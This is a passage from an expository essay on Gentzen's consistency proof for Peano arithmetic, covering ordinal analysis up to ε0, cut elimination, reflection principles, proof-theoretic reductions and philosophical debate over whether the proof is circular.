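and the sequence never stops, because every reduction again ends in the empty sequent. A computer could print it. Induction up to ε0 says there is no such sequence, so there is no such D. Waxman, in *Did Gentzen Prove the Consistency of Arithmetic?*, lists what the metatheory needs for all this. It has to represent derivations and ordinals, define R and Ord, and prove that each reduction lowers the ordinal, and PRA can do every one of these things. The only addition is induction up to ε0, and only for properties without quantifiers. The exact result is

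PRA + quantifier-free induction up to ε0 ⊢ Con(PA)

Rathjen stresses the same restriction in *The art of ordinal analysis*. The induction goes far up the ordinals but applies only to properties that one can check by computation.

### Where ε0 comes from

Gentzen's bookkeeping makes it hard to see why the proof needs ε0 and not some other ordinal. A later version, which *Unprovability in Mathematics* (2021) credits to Kurt Schütte, makes this much clearer by allowing infinite derivations. It replaces the usual rule for introducing "for every x" on the right with the ω-rule:

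from Γ ⇒ Δ, F(0) and Γ ⇒ Δ, F(1) and Γ ⇒ Δ, F(2) and so on, infer Γ ⇒ Δ, ∀x F(x)

The ω-rule has infinitely many premises, one for each number, and makes a separate induction rule unnecessary. Given F(0) and each step from F(n) to F(n + 1), we derive F(1) with one cut, F(2) with two, and so on, and the ω-rule then infers ∀x F(x). Every branch of this tree is finite, but there is no limit on how long the branches get, so the height of the tree is ω. A few more inferences below it might bring the height to ω + 3.

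Any derivation in PA can be turned into an infinite derivation of height ω + m, for some finite m, in which the cut formulas have some maximum complexity k. We then remove the cuts level by level, starting with the most complex. To remove a cut, we insert the proof of the cut formula wherever that formula is used, which adds the two heights together. These additions accumulate throughout the tree, so removing one level of cuts turns a derivation of height α into one of height at most ω^α.

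Take a derivation of height ω + 3 with two levels of cuts. After one round its height is at most ω^(ω+3), and after two rounds it is at most

ω^(ω^(ω+3))

Because ω + 3 is less than ω^ω, this ordinal is less than ω^(ω^(ω^ω)), a tower of four ω's, and is therefore below ε0. A derivation with two hundred levels would need a tower of about two hundred ω's, which is still below ε0. But lemmas in PA can be arbitrarily complex, so no ordinal below ε0 covers all derivations. Once the cuts are gone, nothing left in the derivation can produce the empty sequent.

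Chow describes a cut-free derivation of this kind in terms of a game, which gives it a meaning that someone uneasy about truth can accept. Some sentences are on a board, and you win if one of them becomes a true numerical equation. When you point to an "or" or "there is" sentence, you choose one of its instances and add it to the board. When you point to an "and" or "for every" sentence, your opponent chooses an instance, which replaces the sentence. The derivation, read from the bottom up, is a strategy that wins whatever your opponent does, and its ordinal limits how long the game can last. Gentzen's early versions produced such a strategy for every theorem of PA, and since there is none for 0 = 1, PA does not prove 0 = 1.

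PRA cannot represent infinite trees directly, but it can work with finite names for them. *A Note on Iterated Consistency and Infinite Proofs* (2017) sets out a system of names due to Wilfried Buchholz. If d is an ordinary derivation in PA, [d] names the infinite tree that d unfolds into. If h names a tree, Eh names the tree that results from removing one level of cuts. Roughly, the nth subtree of Eh is E applied to the nth subtree of h. A computer can therefore follow any branch to any finite depth without building the whole tree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchholz and others later found that Gentzen's ordinals for finite derivations and Schütte's heights for infinite ones are closely related.

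### How far PA gets by itself

PA can prove induction up to ω^ω, up to ω^(ω^ω), and up to any other particular ordinal below ε0. It gets there one exponential at a time. Let φ be a property that holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones. We define a new property:

φ′(α): for every β, if φ holds of everything below β, then φ holds of everything below β + ω^α

The new property is also one that holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones:

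- For α = 0, the claim is that φ extends from everything below β to β itself, which is just what we assumed about φ.
- If φ′(α) holds, we can use it to go from β to β + ω^α, again to β + ω^α·2, and by ordinary induction any finite number of times. That covers everything below β + ω^(α+1), so φ′(α + 1) holds.
- If α is a limit, like ω, then everything below β + ω^α is already below β + ω^γ for some smaller γ.

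If PA proves induction up to α for φ′, then φ′(γ) holds for every γ below α, and taking β = 0 shows that φ holds of everything below ω^γ. When α is a limit, φ therefore holds of everything below ω^α. For example, induction up to ω for φ′ gives induction up to ω^ω for φ. Starting with (φ′)′ instead takes us one exponential higher, and each further prime adds another.

Each round adds quantifiers to the formula. PA has induction for formulas with any number of quantifiers, so it can prove induction up to any given tower. Proving induction up to ε0 this way would take infinitely many rounds, but a PA proof is finite. Gödel's theorem shows that PA has no other proof of it either, as long as PA is consistent. PA contains PRA, so if it also proved quantifier-free induction up to ε0, it could carry out Gentzen's argument and prove Con(PA). Gentzen used the same reasoning to explain why a smaller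 ordinal would not have been enough. PA proves induction up to any smaller ordinal, so a consistency proof that needed no more than that could be carried out in PA.

Gentzen's metatheory and PA differ in which formulas their induction covers and how far up the ordinals it goes. PA has induction for every arithmetical formula, but only up to each particular ordinal below ε0. The metatheory's induction goes up to ε0 itself and is restricted to formulas without quantifiers.

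Neither theory contains the other. The metatheory proves Con(PA), which PA does not. Most theorems of PA contain quantifiers, which PRA lacks, so the metatheory cannot express them. It still would not contain PA if we added quantifiers and their logic but left its induction as it is. PA, like every theory that extends it in the same language, proves the consistency of any finite set of its own theorems. The extended metatheory follows from a finite set of true arithmetical axioms. If those axioms also implied all of PA, they would prove their own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem they would be inconsistent, which is impossible because they are true. So the metatheory must lack some of PA's induction.

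### Why descending sequences should end

Since PA cannot prove induction up to ε0, we would like another reason to believe it. Chow gives an informal argument based on the number of opening brackets at the start of an ordinal's list, which he calls the ordinal's height (this is different from the height of a derivation). The height is 1 for 0, 2 for the other natural numbers, 3 for ω and ω^2, and 4 for ω^ω. A smaller ordinal never has a greater height.

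We want to show that a non-increasing sequence of ordinals eventually stops changing, assuming this holds for sequences of lower height.

1. Look at the first entry in each list. These entries have lower height and never increase, so from some point on they are all the same ordinal, b.
2. The number of copies of b at the start of the list can now only fall, so it settles too.
3. If there is anything after the copies of b, the next entry is smaller than b. It settles on some c in the same way, as does the number of copies of c, and so on.
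4. This gives ordinals b > c > d > …, all of lower height than the original ones. A descending sequence of such ordinals has to end, and when it does, the whole list has settled.

A sequence that reaches height 1 has reached 0 and cannot go any lower. This is the base case, and induction on the height proves the remaining cases.

This proof is valid by ordinary standards, but it assumes more than its conclusion might suggest. "The first entry settles" means that after some stage it never changes, and in general no program can tell when that stage has arrived. So the sequence b, c, d, … may be uncomputable even if the original sequence is computable. To apply the result for lower heights to this new sequence, we need that result for uncomputable sequences too, and each further drop in height can lead to sequences that are even harder to define. The proof therefore relies on claims about infinite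 sequences in general, even though it began with sequences a computer can print.

For any fixed height, PA can carry out this argument with enough quantifiers. To cover all heights at once, we need a single induction on the statement that every sequence of height H settles, however complicated its definition, and no formula of PA expresses that statement. Accepting the argument means accepting either arbitrary infinite sequences or the idea that arithmetical definitions of any complexity are meaningful, and the latter is close to what Voevodsky doubted. Gentzen hoped to justify the induction by constructive means instead, and admitted that this task was "no longer purely mathematical".

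### Gödel's functional proof

Gödel found a way to prove the consistency of PA using functions in place of ordinals. He presented it in lectures at Yale in 1941 and published it in 1958 in the journal *Dialectica*, so it is usually called the Dialectica interpretation. Sieg (1998), in *Proof theory*, ranks it and Gentzen's theorem as the two results that mattered most for later work in the field. The proof uses a theory called T, which has no quantifiers but has functions from numbers to numbers, functionals that take those functions as inputs, functionals that take those functionals, and so on, all defined by recursion. Gödel translated each formula of Heyting arithmetic into the form "there is an x such that for every y, A(x, y)", where x and y may be functionals and A has no quantifiers. For example, "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", with R checkable, becomes "there is a function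 f such that for every x, R(x, f(x))". A derivation in Heyting arithmetic then yields a definition of f in T, together with a proof in T that it works. The equation 0 = 1 translates into itself, so a contradiction in Heyting arithmetic would give one in T, and the double-negation translation extends this to PA. PA is therefore consistent if T is. To conclude that PA is consistent without that condition, one has to accept that Gödel's functionals always compute a value. PA cannot prove this, since it would then prove Con(PA).

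### The proof in Coq

Gentzen's argument has many cases, and some of the standard presentations skip details. Bryce and Goré (2026), in *A Formally Verified Constructive Proof of the Consistency of Peano Arithmetic*, checked a version of it with Coq, a proof checker. They used infinite derivations, in which a function supplies the premises of the ω-rule, and gave every derivation a height and a limit on the complexity of its cuts. They found that two well-known textbooks don't calculate the heights of the derivations of PA's axioms in the infinite system. Without those heights, nothing guarantees that the total heights stay below ε0. One of the missing facts is that "A or not A" has a derivation of height at most 2n + 1, where n is the number of logical symbols in A. The derivation of induction depends on this fact because it applies the ω-rule to infinitely many formulas F(0), F(1), F(2),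 …, which all have the same number of logical symbols and therefore the same bound.

If Coq's logic is sound, Bryce and Goré's formalization establishes that PA is consistent and that cut elimination always succeeds. It doesn't establish Gentzen's theorem in the exact form given above, because they proved induction up to ε0 inside Coq instead of taking it as an axiom. They could do this because Coq's logic is far stronger than PRA. They expect their proof to use little of this extra strength, but Coq did not check this. Someone who doubts PA has even less reason to trust Coq's logic, and for them the formalization mainly gives assurance that the long case analysis has no gaps.

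Tlön Uqbar (2026), in *Proof theory and Gentzen's consistency proof in assistants*, asked users of Lean how hard Gentzen's proof would be to formalize. James E. Hanson replied that the weakness of the metatheory is part of what the theorem asserts. Lean can prove Con(PA) fairly easily by checking that its natural numbers satisfy the axioms of PA. But verifying what Gentzen showed would require either a proof checker whose own logic is as weak as PRA with induction up to ε0, or a proof in a stronger checker that this weak theory proves Con(PA). Hanson thought either would be a lot of work.

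## What consistency guarantees about a theory's theorems

Suppose Gentzen's proof has convinced someone that PA is consistent. They then know only that PA does not prove 0 = 1, and may reasonably ask which of its theorems to believe. Hermann Weyl put a similar question to Hilbert in 1925, asking, as Zach reports, why the mere absence of contradictions should make anyone think that mathematics is true. The question has a short and complete answer for one class of theorems.

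### Universal checkable theorems

Let T be a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic, and suppose T proves

∀x P(x)

where P is a property that computation can check for each number. Then every number has P:

1. Suppose some number n lacks P.
2. A calculation shows that n lacks P. T can carry out the calculation, so T proves ¬P(n).
3. T also proves P(n), as an instance of ∀x P(x).
4. T is therefore inconsistent, contrary to our assumption.

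The argument doesn't require T's axioms to be true, or even meaningful. In a 1927 lecture, Hilbert gave the example of Fermat's last theorem. A proof of it might use infinite sets that a finitist rejects, but if the theory used in the proof is consistent, the theorem has no counterexamples.

PRA can carry out this reasoning. It was important for Hilbert because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states, if a finitary theory F proves Con(T), and T proves a universal checkable sentence, then F proves that sentence too. A finitary consistency proof for set theory would have turned every set-theoretic proof of such a sentence into a finitary one.

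The earlier step from outright to conditional proofs is the special case in which the sentence is Con(T). S need only be consistent for its proof of Con(T) to be right. Gentzen's proof can therefore convince slightly more readers. A reader might suspect that some computable sequence of ordinals below ε0 descends forever, yet grant that PRA with induction up to ε0 is consistent. This position is coherent because no finite calculation could show that a sequence descends forever. Such a reader thinks Gentzen's extra assumption is false but must still accept that PA is consistent. However, granting the consistency of Gentzen's metatheory assumes more than granting Con(PA), since by Gödel's second theorem PRA cannot derive the metatheory's consistency from Con(PA).

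### A consistent theory with a false theorem

Let U be PA plus the negation of Con(PA). If U were inconsistent, PA would prove Con(PA). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent, so U is consistent if PA is. Yet U proves that some number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 in PA, which is false if PA is consistent.

U proves that some number codes a derivation of a contradiction in PA, but for each particular number, it also proves by calculation that the number does not code one. This does not make U inconsistent, because a derivation in U is finite and can use only finitely many of these calculations, which never contradict the claim that such a number exists. Similarly, U proves that a program halts if it checks the derivations of PA one by one until it finds a contradiction, although the program actually runs forever.

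U's false axiom doesn't give it any new universal checkable theorems. This follows from a general theorem that Rathjen and Toppel (2019) state for extensions of PA in *On relating theories*, but it also has a direct proof. Suppose U proves a universal checkable sentence A.

1. PA + ¬A proves Con(PA), because PA together with ¬Con(PA) proves A.
2. PA + ¬A also proves that PA proves ¬A, because if A is false, a calculation that PA can carry out will show it.
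3. If PA is consistent and proves ¬A, then adding ¬A to PA creates no contradiction. So PA + ¬A proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + ¬A is inconsistent, which means that PA proves A.

We can therefore trust U on universal checkable sentences, but not on whether programs halt.

### Stronger guarantees

A theory is 1-consistent if, whenever it proves "there is an x such that P(x)" for a checkable property P, such an x exists. U is not 1-consistent. The Π2 theorems of a 1-consistent theory are also true. These have the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where R is checkable. If T proves such a sentence, it proves "there is a y such that R(n, y)" for each number n, and each of these is true if T is 1-consistent. The twin prime conjecture and the claim that an algorithm halts on every input are both Π2 sentences.

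A reflection principle for T asserts that T's theorems in some class are true. We can write it as a list of axioms, one for each sentence A in the class:

Prov_T(⌜A⌝) → A

If A is 0 = 1, the principle "if T proves A, then A" amounts to Con(T). Extending it to all universal sentences with checkable instances adds nothing to Con(T), by the argument above. For existential sentences, the principle amounts to 1-consistency, and allowing sentences with more quantifiers gives stronger principles. Soundness, the truth of all T's theorems, is stronger than any of these. By Tarski's theorem, no single sentence of arithmetic expresses the soundness of PA.

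If PA is sound, each guarantee in the table is strictly weaker than the one below it.

| Guarantee | Theorems it makes true | A theory that has it but lacks the next |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Universal checkable sentences | PA + "PA is inconsistent" |
| 1-consistency | Also claims that a program halts, on one input or on all | PA + "PA is not 1-consistent" |
| Reflection for sentences with up to n alternating quantifiers | All sentences of that complexity | PA + the denial of this principle for PA |
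| Soundness | All sentences | |

A theory is 1-consistent exactly if it stays consistent when we add every true universal checkable sentence as an axiom. No algorithm can list those axioms, but a version of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem still holds for PA with all of them added. This enlarged theory therefore does not prove that PA is 1-consistent, so it stays consistent when we add the sentence "PA is not 1-consistent". It follows that PA with only that sentence added is 1-consistent.

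Proving a stronger guarantee also requires a stronger assumption about the metatheory. "T is 1-consistent" is not a universal checkable sentence, and a merely consistent S can prove it even when it is false. For example, suppose ZFC is consistent, and let S be ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), which is then also consistent. S proves that PA is sound and that ZFC is inconsistent, so it proves that PA + ¬Con(ZFC) is sound, and therefore 1-consistent. But PA + ¬Con(ZFC) proves the false sentence that a search for a contradiction in ZFC would succeed. A proof in S that T is 1-consistent is reliable only if S is itself 1-consistent, while for a proof of Con(T) it is enough that S is consistent.

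### Bounds on what PA can compute

Gentzen's method shows that PA is 1-consistent as well as consistent. Suppose PA proves "there is a y such that R(n, y)", where R is checkable. After we remove the cuts, the derivation is a winning strategy in the game described earlier. The opponent never gets to move in this game, so you name one candidate for y after another. Induction up to ε0, the same principle that rules out a contradiction in PA, implies that this process ends, and it can end only with a y for which R(n, y) holds.

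The ordinals also limit how large y can be. We say that PA proves a function total if it proves that some program for computing it halts on every input. To measure how fast such functions grow, logicians use a sequence of functions indexed by ordinals:

- f₀(n) = n + 1.
- f_(α+1)(n) is the result of starting with n and applying f_α n times.
- At a limit ordinal, n selects a smaller ordinal from a fixed sequence that approaches the limit. For example, f_ω(n) = f_n(n).

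This gives f₁(n) = 2n and f₂(n) = n·2ⁿ. The value f_ω(3), which is f₃(3), already has more than 121 million digits. The function f_ω eventually exceeds any given function that PRA proves total. Each function that PA proves total grows no faster than f_α for some α below ε0, and f_ε0 outgrows them all. A program for f_ε0 halts on every input, but PA cannot prove that it does.

Rathjen and Sieg (2024) report in *Supplement to Proof Theory* that Buchholz and Stanley Wainer found in 1987 how to read such bounds directly off cut-free derivations, by adding to each derivation information that controls the size of the numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, PA has exactly the same Π2 theorems as PRA with quantifier-free induction up to each particular ordinal below ε0. Someone who accepts that induction can accept everything PA proves about algorithms halting, even if they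 find PA's more complex formulas obscure.

### Reductions that preserve theorems

This equivalence is an example of proof-theoretic reduction. A theory T₁ reduces to T₂ for a class of sentences if a primitive recursive function turns every T₁ derivation of a sentence in the class into a T₂ derivation of the same sentence, and PRA proves that it does. The class must include equations such as 0 = 1, so every reduction also proves that T₁ is consistent if T₂ is.

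The converse fails because PRA proves that U is consistent if PA is, but U has a false existential theorem that PA lacks. Rathjen and Toppel therefore argue that a useful reduction between foundational theories must preserve at least the Π2 theorems, so that both theories prove that the same algorithms halt. Many of the best-known conditional proofs easily meet this standard. The natural numbers in Gödel's universe L are the ordinary ones, so relativizing an arithmetical sentence to L doesn't change its meaning. Any proof of such a sentence that uses the axiom of choice or the continuum hypothesis can therefore be turned into a proof in ZF.

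The double-negation translation from PA to HA is another example. It works because "A or not A" becomes "not both not-A and not-not-A", which intuitionistic logic proves, and each induction axiom becomes another induction axiom. A universal checkable sentence, written as an equation with "for every" in front, is its own translation, so PA and HA prove the same universal checkable sentences.

For a sentence that an algorithm halts, the translation gives only "it is not the case that every y fails", and an intuitionist wants an actual y. Harvey Friedman found a simple way to get one. Let E be "there is a y such that R(n, y)". Intuitionistically, "not not E" means

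(E → false) → false

In the HA derivation of this sentence, we replace "false" with E throughout, and every simple equation with "this equation or E". The logical steps remain valid because the only special rule for "false" is that everything follows from it, and each altered equation follows from E. The last line now amounts to (E → E) → E. Since E → E is trivial, HA proves E. The same method works with a variable in place of n, so HA and PA prove the same Π2 sentences.

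According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians before 1932 thought that finitary and intuitionistic mathematics were the same. The translation of Peano arithmetic (PA) into Heyting arithmetic (HA) showed that intuitionistic mathematics is stronger. Someone who accepts HA can trust PA's theorems about whether programs halt, but has no new reason to accept "A or not A" for every A, because the translation replaces the "or" with something weaker.

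### Compactness without infinite sets

WKL₀ is a theory about numbers and sets of numbers. It adds one principle, weak König's lemma, to the computable mathematics of RCA₀. According to this lemma, every infinite tree whose nodes are finite strings of 0s and 1s has an infinite path. The lemma goes beyond computable mathematics because some computable infinite trees have no computable infinite path. Friedman nevertheless used models to show that PRA proves every Π2 theorem of WKL₀. Wilfried Sieg later gave a primitive recursive procedure for converting WKL₀ derivations of these theorems into PRA derivations, so the result can be proved in PRA itself.

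WKL₀ proves a great deal of ordinary mathematics. *Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program* (Simpson 1988) lists examples, including the theorems that a continuous function on a closed bounded rectangle has a maximum, that countable commutative rings have prime ideals, and that differential equations have local solutions. The textbook proof for differential equations uses Ascoli's lemma, which WKL₀ cannot prove, but a harder proof avoids it. WKL₀ can also handle contour integration, a technique from complex analysis, so any Π2 theorem about numbers that number theorists prove by contour integration has an elementary proof in PRA. The version of the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem in Friedman's reduction of PA does not reduce to PRA, because over RCA₀ it implies all of PA, including Con(PRA).

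Simpson estimated that at least 85% of existing mathematics can be developed in WKL₀ or in stronger theories with the same Π2 theorems as PRA. He called this a partial realization of Hilbert's program. He held that finitary reasoning has a clear meaning in the physical world and that all science depends on it, so a reduction to PRA shows that the mathematics is more than a mental game. He did not count Gentzen's ordinals or reductions to intuitionistic theories as contributions to the program, because none of these is finitary. He also answered the objection that reductions don't make infinitary proofs more reliable. He agreed that they don't increase confidence in the formal correctness of those proofs, but said they do show that the proofs' finitarily meaningful conclusions are true.

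That reply skips a step that matters to a strict finitist. The procedure shows that PRA has a derivation of the conclusion A, but getting from "PRA proves A" to A requires a reflection principle for PRA, which PRA does not prove. William Tait argued, as Zach explains, that a finitist can accept each primitive recursive definition but cannot formulate the claim that they are all valid. The finitist would have to produce the derivation in PRA and follow it. Rathjen and Toppel mention that derivations in PRA can be vastly longer than those in WKL₀. No fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the increase, so in some cases nobody could write the derivation down.

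### What a reduction can do for a philosophy

In *What rests on what?* (1993), Solomon Feferman considered reductions between many standpoints, not just reductions to finitism. Suppose a demanding standpoint, such as belief in infinite sets, justifies one theory, and that theory reduces to another that a more modest standpoint justifies. Feferman called this a partial foundational reduction of the demanding standpoint to the modest one. It is partial because it covers only the sentences that the reduction preserves.

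His main application, as Zach describes it, is to the argument that we should believe in sets because they are indispensable to science. Feferman devised a theory W that can express most and perhaps all of the mathematics science uses, and that reduces to PA. He concluded that the needs of science provide almost no evidence about whether uncountable sets exist. He also thought that reductions show philosophers how much mathematics their positions allow them to keep. People who reject infinite sets have to give some up, but they keep far more than critics suppose. Eastaugh (2018), in *Computational reverse mathematics*, calls this kind of inquiry foundational analysis, and takes Simpson's partial realization as one of two case studies.

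Hofweber (2000), in *Proof-Theoretic Reduction as a Philosopher's Tool*, argues that proof-theoretic reductions show less philosophically than their name suggests. They don't show that one theory's objects are really another's. Even a full translation doesn't show that, since one can translate an axiomatized physical theory into arithmetic plus a consistency statement, but physics is not about numbers. Reductions also don't justify treating the reduced theory as a mere tool. If real analysis reduced to finitary mathematics, we could use it to prove finitary theorems, but mathematicians didn't develop it for that purpose. Hofweber accepts that PA's reduction to HA shows that justifying classical arithmetic doesn't require the classical standpoint. I would add that this holds only for the theorems the reduction preserves.

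He also doubts that consistency proofs matter much for the large questions about existence and truth. If our axioms for the real numbers turned out inconsistent, we would probably repair them and go on believing in real numbers, much as mathematicians did with sets. He grants that a proof in a more evident theory might strengthen our confidence that another theory is consistent. He sets this aside as a separate question, but it is the main question for someone who doubts PA.

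Hofweber does find a positive role for consistency proofs in branches of mathematics that rest on stipulation, where mathematicians describe some objects and talk as if they existed, to model part of the world. If the description is inconsistent, they have stipulated nothing. Hofweber holds that arithmetic, by contrast, is objectively true, so a proof in PA that the description is consistent makes the success of the stipulation an objective fact. He admits that both assumptions are controversial, but his assumption about arithmetic is stronger than it needs to be. The consistency claim is a universal checkable sentence, so he needs only that PA is consistent and that sentences of this kind are objectively true or false, not that PA's theorems with many quantifiers are objectively true.

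## Whether Gentzen's proof is circular

Someone who doubts PA can use these guarantees only after finding a reason to believe Con(PA). Gentzen thought his proof supplied one. Nobody in the later debate disputes that the proof is valid, and Bryce and Goré have checked a version by computer. The critics suspect that nobody could have a reason to accept Gentzen's assumptions without already having a reason to accept his conclusion.

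### Early verdicts

In 1936, Gentzen was "inclined to believe" that the part of his proof that uses ordinals was indisputable, which would make the whole proof "a real vindication of the disputable parts of elementary number theory". Others were less impressed. Hermann Weyl reportedly joked that Gentzen had proved induction up to ω by using induction up to ε0, a far larger ordinal. Alfred Tarski reportedly said the proof had increased his confidence in arithmetic "by an epsilon", a pun on ε0 and the letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small positive number. Waxman collects both jokes from second-hand reports and complains that jokes are more common than arguments in this debate.

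Stephen Kleene, in his 1952 textbook, left it to each reader to decide how much security the proof gives arithmetic, since readers will differ over whether induction up to ε0 counts as finitary. Bernays seems to have thought that Gentzen had gone beyond what Hilbert's school used to allow. In a chapter of *Gentzen's Centenary* (Kahle and Rathjen, 2015), Reinhard Kahle notes that Bernays headed his own presentation of the proof "Transgression of the previous methodological standpoint of proof theory". Kahle adds that the exact boundary of the finitary matters less than whether the consistency of the assumptions is beyond reasonable doubt. That seems right, because a doubter needs assumptions they have reason to believe, whether or not Hilbert would have called them finitary.

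Gentzen worried about a different circle, in the meaning of "if A, then B". Constructivists take this to mean that one can turn any proof of A into a proof of B. But a proof of A may contain if–then steps, so the explanation relies on the notion it is meant to explain. According to Yuta Takahashi's 2016 paper in Japanese on the philosophical significance of Gentzen's 1935 proof, Gentzen wanted his consistency proofs to yield a finitary reading of "if" that avoids this circle, but he neither stated that reading explicitly nor argued that it succeeds. Takahashi formulates one for him. Weyl's joke points to another kind of circle, in a person's reasons for believing the proof's premises.

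### When a valid inference teaches nothing

A driver sees that her fuel gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She then infers that the gauge is right, because it reads "full" and the tank is full. After doing this every morning for a month, she concludes that the gauge is very reliable. Her logic is faultless, but she has learned nothing about the gauge, because it was her only reason for thinking that the tank was full. If she had looked into the tank instead, the same inference would have given her evidence that the gauge works.

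Epistemologists say that an inference transmits justification if making it gives a person new or stronger justification for the conclusion. The driver's inference doesn't. Waxman explains failures like hers with a rule that most writers on the subject accept, although they disagree about which cases it covers:

If a person's justification for a premise depends on already having justification for the conclusion, deducing the conclusion from that premise gives them no justification for it.

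The driver may still have good reasons to trust her gauge; perhaps a mechanic tested it last week. The rule implies only that her morning reasoning isn't one of them. Similarly, if Gentzen's proof is circular, that is no reason to doubt PA, but our confidence in PA has to come from something other than the proof.

### Wright's objection

The most explicit argument that the proof is circular is in a footnote to Wright (1994), *About "The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Theorem"*. Crispin Wright argues that whoever trusts Gentzen's proof must understand the ordinals up to ε0, and that this understanding builds on an ordinary understanding of the natural numbers. Such a person has therefore given up any doubt about whether the concept of a natural number is coherent. With one more premise, the objection becomes an argument to which the rule applies:

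1. To have justification for induction up to ε0, one must understand the ordinals up to ε0.
2. To understand those ordinals, one must understand the natural numbers.
3. To understand the natural numbers, one must already have justification for believing that PA is consistent.

If all three are true, any justification for Gentzen's extra axiom depends on justification for Con(PA), and deducing Con(PA) from the axiom does not make Con(PA) any better justified.

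The first premise is hard to deny, because someone who doesn't know what these ordinals are can't have much reason to believe that no sequence of them descends forever.

The second is also true, at least if we don't set too high a standard for "understand". The bracketed lists that stand for ordinals can have any finite length, and so can the lists inside them. Someone who found "any finite length" obscure could not follow the proof. But they also couldn't understand the question of whether PA is consistent, because, as Chow points out, the definition of PA already presupposes that it makes sense to speak of arbitrarily long strings of symbols. Hilbert's school never claimed to do without such assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernays wanted in 1922 to base meaningful mathematics on "primitive intuitive knowledge", and he counted induction on the natural numbers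 as part of that knowledge.

The third premise is the weak one, because people understand the numbers well enough to count, calculate and reason about strings of symbols without having any view about PA. Waxman suggests that the dependence may even run the other way, with our understanding of the natural numbers justifying our belief that PA is consistent.

The third premise is plausible if "understanding the natural numbers" has a richer sense, in which it means grasping them so clearly that every formula of arithmetic, however many quantifiers it has, expresses a definite property, and seeing that induction holds for all those properties. Anyone who understands the numbers in this way has excellent grounds for believing Con(PA). But Gentzen's proof doesn't require that understanding, because it uses a longer induction than PA provides only for properties that one can check by calculation.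 The second premise is therefore supported only in the modest sense and the third only in the richer one, so no single sense of "understanding" supports the whole argument.

Wright allowed that a person might trust the concept of number and still suspect that PA's axioms don't capture it faithfully, because using some "tricksy" predicate in an induction could lead to a contradiction. He doubted that anyone confident in Gentzen's methods could reasonably have this worry, and asked how they would explain it. Voevodsky's unease about properties that no program can decide suggests an answer. Gentzen's axiom isn't about any of those properties, so a person could have this worry about PA but not about the axiom.

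This reply shows that Gentzen's axiom can be stated without complicated properties, but the rule about transmission concerns a person's grounds for believing the axiom, and those grounds may involve such properties. The earlier informal argument for induction up to ε0, for example, relies on arbitrary infinite sequences or on arithmetical definitions of any complexity. If that argument is a person's only reason for believing the axiom, they are in the driver's position, because the same ideas already give them a much shorter argument for Con(PA). A reader with independent grounds for the axiom would be like the driver who looked into the tank. Whether the proof is circular therefore depends on why a particular reader believes the axiom, and Wright's argument fails because it tries to show that every possible reason is circular.

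### The objection from Gödel's theorem

Another version of the charge rests on Gödel's second theorem instead of the concept of number. A proof of Con(PA) must assume something that PA can't prove, and proponents of the charge infer that this assumption must be more doubtful than PA. Voevodsky said that Gentzen's only justification for his induction principle was that it is self-evident, and found this suspicious because Gödel's theorem shows that the usual kinds of induction can't establish it.

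Chow replies that Gentzen gave an inductive argument for the principle rather than simply declaring it self-evident, and that the argument is ordinary by mathematical standards. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour used a far stronger induction to prove the graph minor theorem, a result about networks, and nobody seems to have rejected the theorem for that reason. Chow can make sense of Voevodsky's objection only as a demand that a consistency proof use a system strictly weaker than the one it is about. Gödel's theorem does rule out such proofs, but then the objection applies to every consistency proof for a theory like PA and has nothing to do with ε0.

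Chow also considers a better version of the worry: the principle's statement is finitary, but the ways of justifying it are not. He thinks this is a legitimate subject for debate because nobody has defined "finitary" precisely. He warns that rejecting the justification would also cast doubt on many routine proofs by induction, though a determined doubter may accept that consequence.

### An ordering that hides the conclusion

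Some proofs by induction are circular in the way Weyl's joke suggests. The logician Georg Kreisel devised a way of ordering the natural numbers that can be used to "prove" the consistency of any theory T. To compare two numbers, we check whether any number up to the larger of them codes a derivation of a contradiction in T. If none does, we put the two numbers in their usual order. If one does, we reverse them. We write m ≺ n if m comes before n in this ordering.

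If T is consistent, the check never finds anything, and ≺ is just the usual order 0, 1, 2, … with length ω. If T is inconsistent, let k be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. For example, if k is 1,000, the ordering looks like this:

…, 1002, 1001, 1000, 0, 1, 2, …, 999

and the sequence 1000, 1001, 1002, … descends forever. PRA can therefore prove Con(T) if we add induction along ≺ as an axiom:

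1. Let P(n) say that no number up to n codes a contradiction in T. This is a checkable property.
2. If P fails for n, it also fails for n + 1.
3. In that case n + 1 ≺ n, because the check has found a contradiction and the ordering runs backwards from there.
4. So whenever P fails for a number, it also fails for one that comes earlier in ≺. Induction along ≺ rules this out, so P holds for every number, and T is consistent.

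With ZFC as T, this is a four-line proof that set theory is consistent. It uses induction on a checkable property along an ordering that has length ω if ZFC is consistent, while Gentzen's proof needs an ordering of length ε0. But the only reason to believe that ≺ has no infinite descending sequence is that T has no contradictions, so the proof gives someone who doubts T's consistency no reason to accept it. PRA can even prove that the axiom and Con(T) are equivalent. If T is consistent, ≺ is the usual order, and ordinary induction suffices to prove the axiom. Weyl's joke compares inductions by their length, but Kreisel's example shows that length is a poor guide to how much an induction assumes.

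Gentzen's ordering is different, because one can compare two bracketed lists without any reference to PA. The normal form behind these lists goes back to Georg Cantor, whose interest in ordinals had nothing to do with the consistency of formal theories. Someone who had never heard of PA could study the lists and form a view about whether descending sequences of them end.

If PA is consistent, induction up to ε0 is also strictly stronger than Con(PA), because PRA with Con(PA) as an extra axiom doesn't prove the induction principle. Con(PA) is a claim that every number has a certain checkable property, and adding a true axiom of that form doesn't help PRA prove any new fast-growing function total. Adding induction up to ε0 does help, since it makes it possible to prove that f_ω is total, and f_ω outgrows every primitive recursive function. Gentzen therefore assumes more than he concludes, but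 his axiom has content of its own, which someone might have separate reasons to believe.

A definition that separates "natural" orderings from rigged ones would be useful. Waxman reports that proof theorists largely agree in practice about which orderings are natural, but that Michael Rathjen considers it futile to look for a formal definition that excludes every pathological case. The rule about transmission applies case by case, and it gives a clear result for Kreisel's ordering.

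### The argument from true axioms

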